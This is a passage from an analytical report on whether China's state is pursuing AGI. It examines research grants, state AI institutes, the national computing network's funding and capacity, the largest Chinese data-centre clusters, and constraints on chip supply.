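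Shanghai's programme has the most ambitious title and some of the smallest grants. In April 2025 the city and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory invited proposals for basic research on "general AI large models". The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025) lists research directions including robots that teach themselves new skills and models that keep learning after training. Each project in these directions would receive 500,000 yuan, or about $71,000, in its first phase.

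That October the city approved 21 projects and gave them a total of 9.75 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a year's work, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality's *关于2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项的立项通知* (2025). Thirteen of the projects went to Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a research institute linked to Shanghai Jiao Tong. The commission's full list, *2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项（第一批）立项清单*, includes agents that can plan long tasks, robots that combine sight and touch, and a model to explain how traditional Chinese medicines work. Three of the 21 projects are studies of policy or research trends, one of them on how to manage the programme and assess its results.

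Small grants are normal for basic research in Shanghai. The city's natural-science fund gave 231 million yuan to 1,006 projects in 2025, an average of 230,000 each, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality's *关于上海市2025年度基础研究计划“自然科学基金”项目立项的通知* (2025). The 21 projects on general AI large models received about twice that average, but their total still suggests a low priority. In the same year the city awarded nearly three times as much, 26 million yuan, to 59 projects in popular science and science communication, according to the commission's *关于上海市2025年度创新生态建设计划“科普与科技传播”项目立项的通知* (2025). However, the 21 AI projects were only a first batch, and the city has other ways to pay for AI, including its investment funds.

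Another Shanghai programme shows how broadly the term "general AI" is now used. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) invited companies to compete on "new-generation general AI", which it divided into robotics, scientific research, spatial intelligence, swarms and brain-inspired systems. The robotics part extends to joints and batteries, so a total of all spending labelled general AI would include some spending on batteries.

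### The state-backed institutes

The grant calls understate what the state spends on this kind of work because competitive grants usually exclude the core funding of research institutes, four of which matter most here.

Of the public research institutes, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has the clearest mission. China set it up in 2020 under Zhu Songchun, who had spent 18 years running a centre for computer vision, cognition and robotics at the University of California, Los Angeles. CSET describes it as closely integrated with Peking and Tsinghua universities. In October 2022 it became the host of China's only National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence, which shows that central officials were willing to give AGI research formal status before ChatGPT made the subject popular. A year earlier, the city had announced a "General Artificial Intelligence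 Innovation Park" nearby.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a separate organisation with a similar name. Its head at the time of CSET's study was Huang Tiejun, a specialist in neuromorphic computing (chips designed to work like networks of neurons) who strongly advocated building superintelligence.

Gao Wen, who runs Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. ChinaTalk's Believer points out that in February 2025 he wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". This is better evidence than most that someone with access to China's leaders expects AGI. But Gao is a scientist whose laboratory would gain from a bigger national effort, and a briefing doesn't mean Xi agreed with him.

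Shanghai AI Laboratory is more closely tied to the city's grant-making. NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025) says one purpose of the general AI programme was to make better use of the laboratory as an innovation platform. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also co-chaired the Bank of China launch.

In late 2022, Peking University and the Wuhan city government founded an AI institute in Wuhan, with Zhu as chief scientist and a team to oversee the use of AGI in the region. CSET's researchers suspect that Beijing does the research while other cities, especially Wuhan, test and deploy the results, but they say their data on this is limited.

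### Is China's AGI research real?

CSET's 2023 study, the most thorough on this question, found that Chinese scientists who claimed to be working towards AGI were doing relevant research. William Hannas, a former CIA analyst, and three colleagues listed a dozen categories of ability or method that today's AI might still lack, such as common sense, memory, imagination and learning through a robot's body. They searched in Chinese and English for relevant papers from 2018 to 2022, had experts judge the results, and used the best papers' authors and references to find more.

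The final set contained 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Chinese scientists were working in every category, and 61 of the papers discussed AGI in general without addressing a particular problem. The researchers concluded that China's effort was genuine and drew on a broad base of talent, most of it in Beijing. They attribute 70 per cent of the papers to five institutions in the capital, including BIGAI. That share is probably too high, because it adds together the institutions' separate counts, and a paper with authors at two of them could be counted twice.

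The study is good evidence that the scientists are serious, but weaker evidence about China's priorities, because the selection was meant to find only AGI research. The team discarded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, face recognition and other applications, and say that routine applied work far outnumbered the AGI research. Their categories are also broad. Better pattern recognition and robot navigation may be steps towards AGI, but a scientist could spend a career on either without thinking about AGI. The researchers acknowledge that other people could not reproduce the experts' choices, and they didn't apply the same method to another country. A search of American, British or Japanese journals would surely find many similar papers.

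The main objection is that funding a researcher's interest does not show that the leadership expects AGI. A professor who studies brain-like networks chose the subject herself, perhaps twenty years ago, and may think AGI is fifty years away. Her grant shows only that a committee thought her proposal was worth a few million yuan. Large countries also fund research into nuclear fusion and the origin of life without expecting results within five years.

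CSET's researchers would reply that interest in general AI comes from the top, because the State Council's 2017 plan names it as a key to leading the world in AI. But Heide says the same plan rarely mentions general systems. Both can be right if the State Council thought general AI was important in the long run but gave most of its attention to nearer goals. The megaproject's calls fit that reading, since they put a little money into theories of intelligence and much of the rest into hospitals, factories and farms.

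### What if AGI turned out to be cheap?

Many of these scientists doubt that bigger models and more chips will be enough to reach AGI. Some take the brain, which uses very little power, as a model. Others work on embodied AI, in which a system learns by moving a robot body through the world. CSET's researchers expect such work to need less computing. If China's leaders believed this work would lead to AGI, they could expect AGI soon without building a giant cluster, and the size of their spending would be a poor guide to their expectations.

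In the invented example, the missing cluster lowered the analyst's estimate from 20 per cent to about 8. Suppose instead that half of all believers prefer cheap routes and never want a cluster, while 30 per cent of the other half lack one, as before. Then 65 per cent of believers would lack a cluster, and its absence would lower her estimate only to about 15 per cent.

The objection has some force, but it depends on leaders being confident in routes to AGI that need less compute. Beijing's officials did support alternative approaches in 2023, but in the same documents they called the shortage of compute urgent, which would be strange if they thought AGI could be built without it. The science ministry also wanted its foundation-model teams to work at the scale of 100 billion parameters.

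Even a route to AGI that needed a hundredth of the compute of an American laboratory would still need engineers, robots, data and years of salaries. A government that thought it would work within a few years would have every reason to pay for all of them, and would be unlikely to offer only $71,000 for a year. Grants of that size make more sense as a way to continue research on many approaches in case one starts to look promising. Brain-inspired chips and capable robots are also clearly useful to a manufacturing country with an ageing population, whether or not they ever lead to AGI.

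Some routes to AGI might be cheap, so it makes sense to look at people as well as money. The bomb programme absorbed most of the researchers at dozens of institutes. By contrast, the papers in CSET's study had authors at 370 Chinese institutions. Of the 1,760 authors CSET recorded by name, only 245 had written more than one of the papers.

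## What is the national computing network for?

Data centres cost far more than research grants and are the part of China's AI spending closest in scale to the Manhattan Project. The state plans to link data centres across the country into one system, the national computing network, so that a company in Shanghai could rent processing power from a machine in the Gobi Desert. One of the network's best-known advocates is Gao Wen, the laboratory head who wrote about the transition to "strong AI". But in Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), he describes its purpose modestly, saying that computing power should be as convenient to use as electricity.

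### Hubs, cables and platforms

The network grew out of "East Data, West Computing", a project that began in February 2022. Much of the demand for computing is in the crowded east of China, while the west has more spare land, wind and sunshine. According to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, planners chose eight regions as national computing hubs, with ten "national computing clusters" across 14 provinces and other provincial-level regions. A national computing cluster is more like an industrial estate, where many companies run separate data centres, than a training cluster.

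The five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for turning this into a national network with several tiers of data centres. In April 2026 the Politburo included it in the "Six Networks", an infrastructure programme that also covers water, power grids, communications, underground pipes and logistics. Officials call the layout "8+10+3"; the "3" refers to zones where planners coordinate data centres with the electricity supply.

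By the end of 2025, companies had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs. Li Chao, a spokesperson for the NDRC, said in *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026) that the delay in sending data between hubs, or from any province to a hub, was below 20 milliseconds. Someone waiting for a chatbot's answer would not notice a delay that short.

Customers also need a way to find free machines, so China is building scheduling platforms, where data-centre owners list their capacity and software matches it to customers' jobs. One large node, in the central city of Zhengzhou, has 60,000 Chinese AI chips, according to CCTV's *解码基建布局 “六张网”织出高质量发展新脉络* (2026). An executive at Sugon, the computer maker involved, told Xinhua that scheduling had raised the use of machines across its network from under 50 per cent to full. But he was promoting his company's product, and few computer systems run at full capacity for long.

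Several platforms have similar names but different functions. A monitoring and scheduling platform had connected to about 70 per cent of the country's AI computing by July 2026. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that a separate national marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and 200 providers by September. Yicai's *三部门：优化算力资源供给 构建“枢纽—区域—边缘”多层级算力设施架构* (2026) reports that in November MIIT, the NDRC and the internet regulator said they would build a single national platform to monitor and schedule computing. That suggests the existing platforms don't yet do all of this. Li had said in June that the technology for monitoring and scheduling still needed a breakthrough.

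### Who builds, owns and uses it

Much of the network consists of data centres that companies build for themselves. In Inner Mongolia, a northern region with one of the eight hubs, wind and solar power costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and operators can cool their machines with outside air for nearly ten months a year. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have set up there, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan.

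Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 89 data-centre projects by June 2026, with owners including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Apple. Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布* puts the total investment at more than 500 billion yuan. This is probably the full planned cost of projects at every stage, because the city's computing industry took in only 5.68 billion yuan of revenue between January and August, according to CGTN's *From 'potato capital' to 'token city'* (2026). Revenue may also understate the activity, since a company that uses its own data centre has no customer to charge. Planned investment can far exceed the cost of the initial building work. The first phase of a 26.2 billion yuan project in Langfang, near Beijing, accounts for only 3 billion yuan.

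State-owned companies are the other main builders, especially China Mobile and China Telecom, which also run the cables. Banks lend to both groups. In September 2026, Bank of China and several partners promised the computing industry at least 300 billion yuan of financial support by 2030, covering at least 100 major data centres, according to Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). Some of this support could also count towards the bank's trillion-yuan AI pledge.

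The network has a wide range of users. AI companies train and run large models at the hubs, and carmakers use them to develop self-driving systems. CCTV's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026) also describes uses in oilfield monitoring, elderly care, government help desks and a system in Inner Mongolia that recognises individual cows by their faces. UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) cites an official in Hubei, a central Chinese province that gives out computing vouchers, who says the main users are in chip design, healthcare, scientific innovation and animation.

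### Two trillion yuan or four?

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* put the cost of the network at $295 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with a government draft. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reported that an NDRC spokesperson gave a public estimate twice as large on 31 July.

| | Draft plan (Bloomberg) | NDRC estimate (Xinhua) |
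|---|---|---|
| Amount | $295 billion, or about 2 trillion yuan | 4 trillion yuan, or about $589 billion |
| Period | Five years | 2026–2030 |
| Who invests or builds | State telecoms companies run most of the data centres | Mainly enterprises |
| Source of money | Mainly government bonds and state funds, with some bank loans and private capital | Mainly enterprises' own investment |
| Private technology companies | Excludes spending by firms such as Alibaba and Tencent | Expects "enormous room" for private investment |
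| Status | Early draft that could change | Official forecast, not a budget |

Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan may be the state-led half of the NDRC's 4 trillion, with private companies supplying most of the rest. That is the simplest way to reconcile the two figures, but no official has confirmed it. "Enterprises" in China include state-owned ones, so China Mobile's spending could be in both figures. Adding them to make 6 trillion would probably count a lot of money twice. Bloomberg's sources also gave a larger total of at least $735 billion, or about 5 trillion yuan, but that includes connecting the power grid to the project.

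Under the draft, Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, including the AI chips, and the government would aim to connect the country's scattered data centres by 2028. Neither detail is in the NDRC's forecast. The chip quota is good evidence that the government wants self-reliance. The 2028 deadline is fairly tight, but linking existing data centres is much quicker than building new ones. Bloomberg connects the goal with wider use of AI in healthcare, transport and city management.

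No final version of this plan seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Several official documents mention the network, but only in a few lines each. In October, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on advanced technology and industry. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) lists the network among their initiatives, alongside a national blockchain network. Later that month, the party's commission for cybersecurity and IT published a plan to speed up the network and coordinate it with electricity and communications, according to Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026). At the end of October, *强基赋能 夯实高质量发展底座* (Dai and Zhao, 2026) reviewed the new national plans for the Six Networks. For computing, it drew mainly on a plan for the information and communications industry, in which officials promise more work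 on adapting systems to Chinese chips.

Under the November plan for communications networks, officials want companies to build clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips "in an orderly manner", with links of 400 and 800 gigabits a second between the hubs and places of high demand, according to Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks*. Parts of the draft may therefore be reaching public policy through other plans, without the 2 trillion yuan or the 80 per cent quota.

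The network is large enough to be an AGI project, but its funding and uses suggest a broader purpose. Four trillion yuan over five years averages 800 billion a year, well above the roughly 560 billion that would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Even Bloomberg's lower figure averages 400 billion a year. But the American government paid for the whole Manhattan Project to get one weapon, while companies are expected to invest most of the 4 trillion yuan for their own reasons. The money pays for machines that run chatbots, factories and animation studios as well as machines that train frontier models. Li said in June that market forces would play the "decisive role" in construction, and a government determined to reach AGI would be unlikely to leave the main decisions to the market.

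### What 2,185 EFLOPS means

Officials measure the network's growth in EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second). By their count, China's "intelligent computing" (computing on AI chips) grew from 1,882 EFLOPS in March 2026 to 2,185 in June, 177 per cent more than a year earlier, and reached 2,592 by the end of September. Even growth this fast is weak evidence of an attempt to build AGI, because the total leaves out most of what matters for training a frontier model.

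The first complication is numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. A chip can do more calculations per second if each number has fewer bits. Economic Information Daily says the June total is for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Many newer chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the same machines could total over 4,000 EFLOPS if all of them supported that format. Totals for different countries or companies are comparable only if they use the same precision, and Xinhua's English report on the June figure doesn't specify the precision.

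The mix of chips also matters. Nvidia's H100, a popular training chip from 2022, can do roughly a million billion 16-bit calculations a second, so 2,185 EFLOPS equals about 2.2 million H100s on paper. But the same total could come from 11 million chips a fifth as fast. Those would be fine for many small jobs, such as answering separate customers' questions. They would be much worse for training one large model, because many more chips would have to exchange results and they would spend more time waiting. Training also depends on each chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which EFLOPS don't measure.

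Installed capacity also differs from the work machines do. The official total adds up what chips could do at full speed. Even in a well-run training job, chips often reach no more than half that speed because they have to wait for data, and a chip with no customer does no work. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, made a similar point in October 2026 in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal. In Ginger River Review's translation, he writes that China has the world's second-largest computing capacity but that this doesn't guarantee it leads in using it.

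The total covers the whole country, so it presumably includes chips that belong to private companies. The state could not use every chip for a single project without taking those from their owners. UDN reported that one national service platform had gathered 362 EFLOPS of listed resources by the end of September. That is about 14 per cent of the country's AI computing, and some of those machines may have been busy. The official total does not show how many of China's chips are idle or how many are in one place.

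### Stimulus, regions and access

The Chinese government gives several reasons for building the network, and none of them depends on AGI. Economic growth is the most prominent. The NDRC presents the Six Networks as a way to expand domestic demand and stabilise the economy, and puts investment in all six at more than 7 trillion yuan in 2026 alone. If companies spend the 4 trillion yuan for computing in equal yearly amounts, each year's spending would be about a ninth of that total. Dai and Zhao, who write for Xinhua, describe the programme as a way to increase investment and growth and to support industrial upgrading.

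Stimulus explains why Beijing wants to build something, but not why it chose data centres over more roads. One likely reason is that people are using AI much more. In March 2026 Chinese users and companies used more than 140 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, over a thousand times as many as two years earlier, according to Xinhua. A government that expected AI to remain a useful office tool would still want a lot more computing to meet that demand. MIIT gave a similar reason for the communications network, which it wants to build "moderately ahead of demand" (Global Times, *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*).

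Another reason for the network is regional development. Poorer regions in the north and west have cheap electricity and want new industries, while companies in the east want cheaper computing. When Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab on 16 October 2026, he called the network an important decision by the party leadership. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he asked officials to run the finished data centres efficiently, complete the others on schedule and turn the region's strength in computing into economic development. He spoke about green electricity, water and the wider economy.

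Ginger River Review adds that Xi warned against disorderly expansion and excessive competition. A leader who expected AGI within a few years and wanted to get there first would have more reason to fear building too little, so the warning is some evidence that Xi doesn't think this way. It isn't decisive, because a leader who wanted AGI would also object if dozens of local governments bought scarce chips for data centres that nobody needs, leaving fewer for everyone else.

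Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the research firm Trivium China, emphasises this kind of waste. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), she argues that US export controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the chips it already has. The network sends work to underused data centres. Central planners are also taking back control of where new ones go, because local officials built many of the existing ones to meet targets without checking demand. Schaefer thinks the state can do little more to speed up Chinese chipmaking but can organise infrastructure well. On her account, the network is mainly a response to the chip shortage, which fits self-reliance and industrial upgrading better than a race to AGI.

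The last stated aim is wider access. MIIT wants small companies to be able to rent computing that they cannot afford to buy. He Baohong, chief engineer of a research academy under MIIT, told Economic Information Daily that policymakers had shifted their focus from building data centres to whether companies could find and use them. That priority fits industrial upgrading. A government racing to build AGI would care much less about whether small companies, such as an animation studio in Hubei, could get discounted computing.

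### Could the same network serve an AGI effort?

The stated aims may be incomplete, as they were for the 1956 science plan. The best argument that the network could help China build AGI comes from Liu's *Qiushi* article. He argues that China cannot simply copy the Western approach, because foreign restrictions limit its access to advanced chips, and that it should make up for weaker chips with better networks. He wants to combine computing centres across China into "one immense supercomputer". He cites Chinese tests in which training large models across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 per cent as efficient as training them at a single site.

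If this worked at full scale, a government could train a frontier model without putting all its chips in one place. The missing cluster in the invented example would then not rule out a serious AGI effort, because the government could be using a network of medium-sized data centres instead.

Training across distant sites is difficult because the sites have to exchange updates to the model. In one common method, each site trains its own copy on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each would take 40 seconds to send over a single 400-gigabit link. If each training step took five seconds and the sites combined their changes after every step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Combining changes every 200 steps would add a 40-second wait to each 1,000 seconds of work, leaving the chips idle only about 4 per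 cent of the time.

So a figure like 98 per cent is believable. But exchanging results less often may also produce a worse model, and a method that works in a test with a modest model and a few thousand chips might not work with a hundred times as many. The network has to be very reliable too. Liu reports that on ordinary networks, losing 0.5 per cent of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1 per cent reduces it almost to zero. Connecting different makes of chip is also difficult, and China Mobile's general manager still lists it among his company's priorities.

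Other features of the network would help an AGI programme too:

- The monitoring platform already covers about 70 per cent of the country's AI computing, so officials who wanted to take over chips would know where to find many of them.
- If state telecoms companies ran most of the new data centres, as in Bloomberg's draft, leaders could redirect them more easily than they could Alibaba's.
- The hubs already have large sites with plenty of electricity, which fits buying options.
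- The five-year plan itself has some relevant language. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes in DigiChina that planners want to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters and the development of AGI.

All of this would be useful to leaders who expected AGI, but leaders who only wanted cheaper computing for industry would build nearly the same thing. Liu cites the AI industry, smart manufacturing and national defence as reasons for the network. His laboratory specialises in networks, so he has a professional interest in the country building one. *Qiushi* published him on the day Xi was in Ulanqab, so his views are probably at least acceptable to the leadership.

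The location of new chips is better evidence than the network's cables of whether China's leaders expect AGI. Linking distant sites makes sense for chips that companies have already installed around the country, but when a government is buying new chips, it is a poor substitute for building one large site. Leaders in a hurry could send the next few hundred thousand Chinese chips to a single hub and use the network for everything else. The published plans instead spread new capacity across hubs, regional centres and small local sites, and leave much of the allocation to market forces.

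## Is the computing power concentrated enough to train frontier models?

Training a frontier model may require tens of thousands of closely linked chips for months, while the chips used to answer users' questions can be scattered across the country. The size of China's largest clusters is therefore better evidence than its total computing power of whether its leaders expect AGI.

American companies have been concentrating their chips quickly. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that larger sites help developers train more capable models. Nearly all of this growth has been private. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' machines had outpaced those of governments and universities, so the lack of a giant state cluster would not by itself make China unusual.

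The size of the largest single site is a weaker test if distant sites can be linked to train one model. Liu Yunjie claims 98 per cent efficiency for a test network that links 40 cities and opened in December 2025, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. If frontier models could be trained across such a network that efficiently, analysts would need to add up the computing power of the largest few sites.

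A large cluster may also be built for something other than training. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, which would be one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. But according to TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, the company intends to use them to answer users' queries and has no current plans to train models on them.

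### The largest known sites

The best public estimates come from satellite photographs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch counted the cooling units on each building and used the amount of heat they could remove to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use. It left out one of the three zones because that zone had too little cooling for AI servers. It used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were available when each building opened.

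Cottier and Bye estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the less advanced 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that H100 equivalents compare chips by their top speed on 8-bit numbers. Like EFLOPS, the measure therefore ignores memory and connections.

The table compares the campus with two other Chinese sites and the largest American one. The Chinese figures are from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), and the American figures are from its list of the world's largest AI data centres. Power means the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling.

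| Site | Main chips | H100 equivalents | Power | Owner | User | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Nvidia | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | Not listed | November 2026 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | Possibly ByteDance | Possibly ByteDance | October 2026 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | Huawei | Probably varied | November 2026 |
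| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 MW | Alibaba | Probably Alibaba | July 2026 |

Colossus 2 has about 12 times the computing power of Ulanqab, the largest Chinese site in the table. A training job that took all of Colossus 2 a month would take all of Ulanqab about a year, even if the Chinese chips worked together equally well. The world's largest site passed 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, so on this measure China's largest known site is roughly two years behind.

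Even so, 123,000 H100 equivalents are enough to train a large modern model. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on only 50,000 Chinese chips, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. China probably has enough computing power in one place to train a model that would have been at the frontier a year or two ago, but not enough to match the largest training runs American companies can now attempt.

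These estimates could be well off. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its power figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, and that its coverage is incomplete. Errors of that size would not close a twelvefold gap. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main hubs and found only two sites, Ulanqab and another Huawei campus in the eastern city of Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

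The most interesting site missing from the table is Sugon 8000, a cluster in a single building in Zhengzhou. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026) calls it the first domestically developed cluster of 100,000 "cards" (circuit boards that carry AI chips), completed on 10 July 2026. If the state newspaper is right, ChinaTalk's Skeptic is out of date in saying, in early 2025, that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. But the number of cards doesn't show how powerful the cluster is, because cards vary in power. Its designers wanted it to switch between AI and precise scientific calculations, and they connected it to a national network of supercomputers. Because it is meant for climate scientists and drug researchers as well as AI companies, it is only weak evidence that the state is trying to build AGI.

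More large clusters are coming. VNET's site may reach 388,000 H100 equivalents by the third quarter of 2027, about a quarter of what Colossus 2 already has. JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads plan to build a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*. They intend to use it for training and running models, and to rent capacity to companies across industries. Horinger is growing more slowly. Its buildings have each taken about two years to go from shell to operation, and Epoch AI expects the campus to reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

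The state telecoms companies have the largest plans. China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale parks, and its contracts for AI data centres exceed 7 gigawatts, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That is more than five times the power of Colossus 2, but contracted capacity may not yet contain working chips. At the computing power per gigawatt of Horinger and Ulanqab, 7 gigawatts of Huawei chips would equal about 3.5 million H100s, more than the official national total in September 2026. China Mobile will either need many years of chip production to fill its parks or use much of the space for ordinary servers.

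The working sites linked to the telecoms companies are smaller or shared. China Telecom and Alibaba opened one in southern China in April 2026 with 10,000 of Alibaba's own chips, according to *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* (Joshi, 2026). The hub at Wuhu is a joint project of Huawei and all three state telecoms companies and serves Shanghai and other nearby cities, according to *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate* (Chang and Li).

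Even the growth of very large sites in Inner Mongolia has a simpler explanation than an expectation of AGI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Beijing wants western data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar power, and that the new five-year plan treats computing as a load to connect directly to clean energy. Planners with surplus electricity would have reason to build data centres in Ulanqab whether or not they expected AGI.

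### Scattered and idle data centres

China also has many smaller sites. It had 633 large data centres in 2023, and another 60 specialised for AI, according to Hanso (2025). Many local governments were racing to build more at the time. ChinaTalk's Skeptic describes the result as chips "smeared like peanut butter on a bagel" and says many of the small clusters are underused.

Tom's Hardware reports that companies proposed 39 AI data centres in western China with about 115,000 Nvidia chips in all, 80,500 of them at a single site. The other 38 sites would have averaged about 900 chips each, far too few to train a frontier model. It was also unclear whether the companies could get the chips, which Nvidia cannot sell to China without a US licence.

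Estimates of China's idle computing power vary with what they measure. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China uses about 28 per cent of its cloud capacity, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that keep their own machines and compete for the same few AI chips. Yet in the new district around Huawei's Horinger campus, about 76 per cent of the racks reportedly hold equipment. Neither figure shows how heavily the AI chips are used, because the equipment in a full rack can sit idle and a cloud company's ordinary servers may be used much less than its AI chips.

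The waste is weak evidence of what the top leaders expect, because mayors and provincial officials caused most of it. The top leaders' response to it is more useful evidence. In 2024 the government set a target of using at least 60 per cent of data-centre capacity nationwide, according to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. By September 2026 officials had also approved 17 regional nodes for linking computing centres and were trying out "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small companies. These measures make the scattered machines easier to rent, but they don't gather the best chips in one place, which leaders in a race to AGI might have ordered.

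There are some signs that planners now want larger clusters. In September 2026 MIIT published a plan that calls for the "orderly" deployment of clusters with 10,000, 100,000 or more cards, up from the 1,024 chips that the ministry wanted for its general AI projects in 2023. The plan also calls for computing that suits particular applications and for more use of Chinese chips, but it doesn't specify where the clusters should be built or who should own them. Officials who expect AI to remain a business tool would also want some large clusters, because Chinese companies need them to compete.

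### Does China simply lack the chips?

ChinaTalk's Believer says that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they had the chips.

Huawei is China's largest domestic supplier of AI chips. It shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI estimates that customers had bought 907,000 of the better model, the 910C, by the end of March 2026. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so together they would equal roughly 690,000 H100s. Even if they were all in one building, they would provide less than half the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

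Much of this output depended on foreign parts. SemiAnalysis found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the main component of most 910B and 910C chips, and Samsung of South Korea had supplied memory. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working, has since become the tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use in 2026, though the gap should narrow to 11 times in 2028. China can't remove this limit quickly by spending more, because it first has to learn to make the memory in large quantities.

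Chinese companies can also buy Nvidia chips legally when both governments allow it. The Zhangbei data centre uses H20s, which Nvidia designed to be weak enough to comply with the US rules at the time. Zhangbei has almost the same power supply as Horinger but about two-fifths of its computing power. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, and Nvidia then sold none in China for a quarter, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. The US government allowed sales again that July, and in December it approved the much stronger H200 for selected Chinese customers.

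Other chips arrive illegally. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* says that B300 chips, which Nvidia cannot legally sell to China, turned up there in a data centre used by China Telecom, a large state company. Outsiders don't know how many smuggled chips there are, and such chips are hard to gather openly in one giant cluster.

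Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an American think tank's estimate that this remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. It also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. DePue made the claim on social media, and it would need better evidence. But there is enough demand for rented chips that the US government issued new rules against the practice in November 2026. Some of the most concentrated computing power that Chinese labs use may therefore be outside China, where Beijing can't direct it.

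ChinaTalk's Skeptic replies that the shortage is only part of the explanation. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. Later figures support a version of this argument. Half of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would match the computing power of about 345,000 H100s. A site with that many chips would be nearly three times as powerful as the one at Ulanqab and about a quarter as powerful as Colossus 2.

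The Skeptic's view that chips are thinly spread fits the older chips better than the 910C. Horinger alone had taken about 11 per cent of the 910Cs by August 2026. If Epoch AI is right that Ulanqab has about 160,000 more, the two sites together hold nearly 30 per cent of the 910C stock, which is quite concentrated. But Huawei owns one site, and ByteDance may own the other. The companies seem to have concentrated these chips for their own customers and products, and there is no sign that the Politburo told them to.

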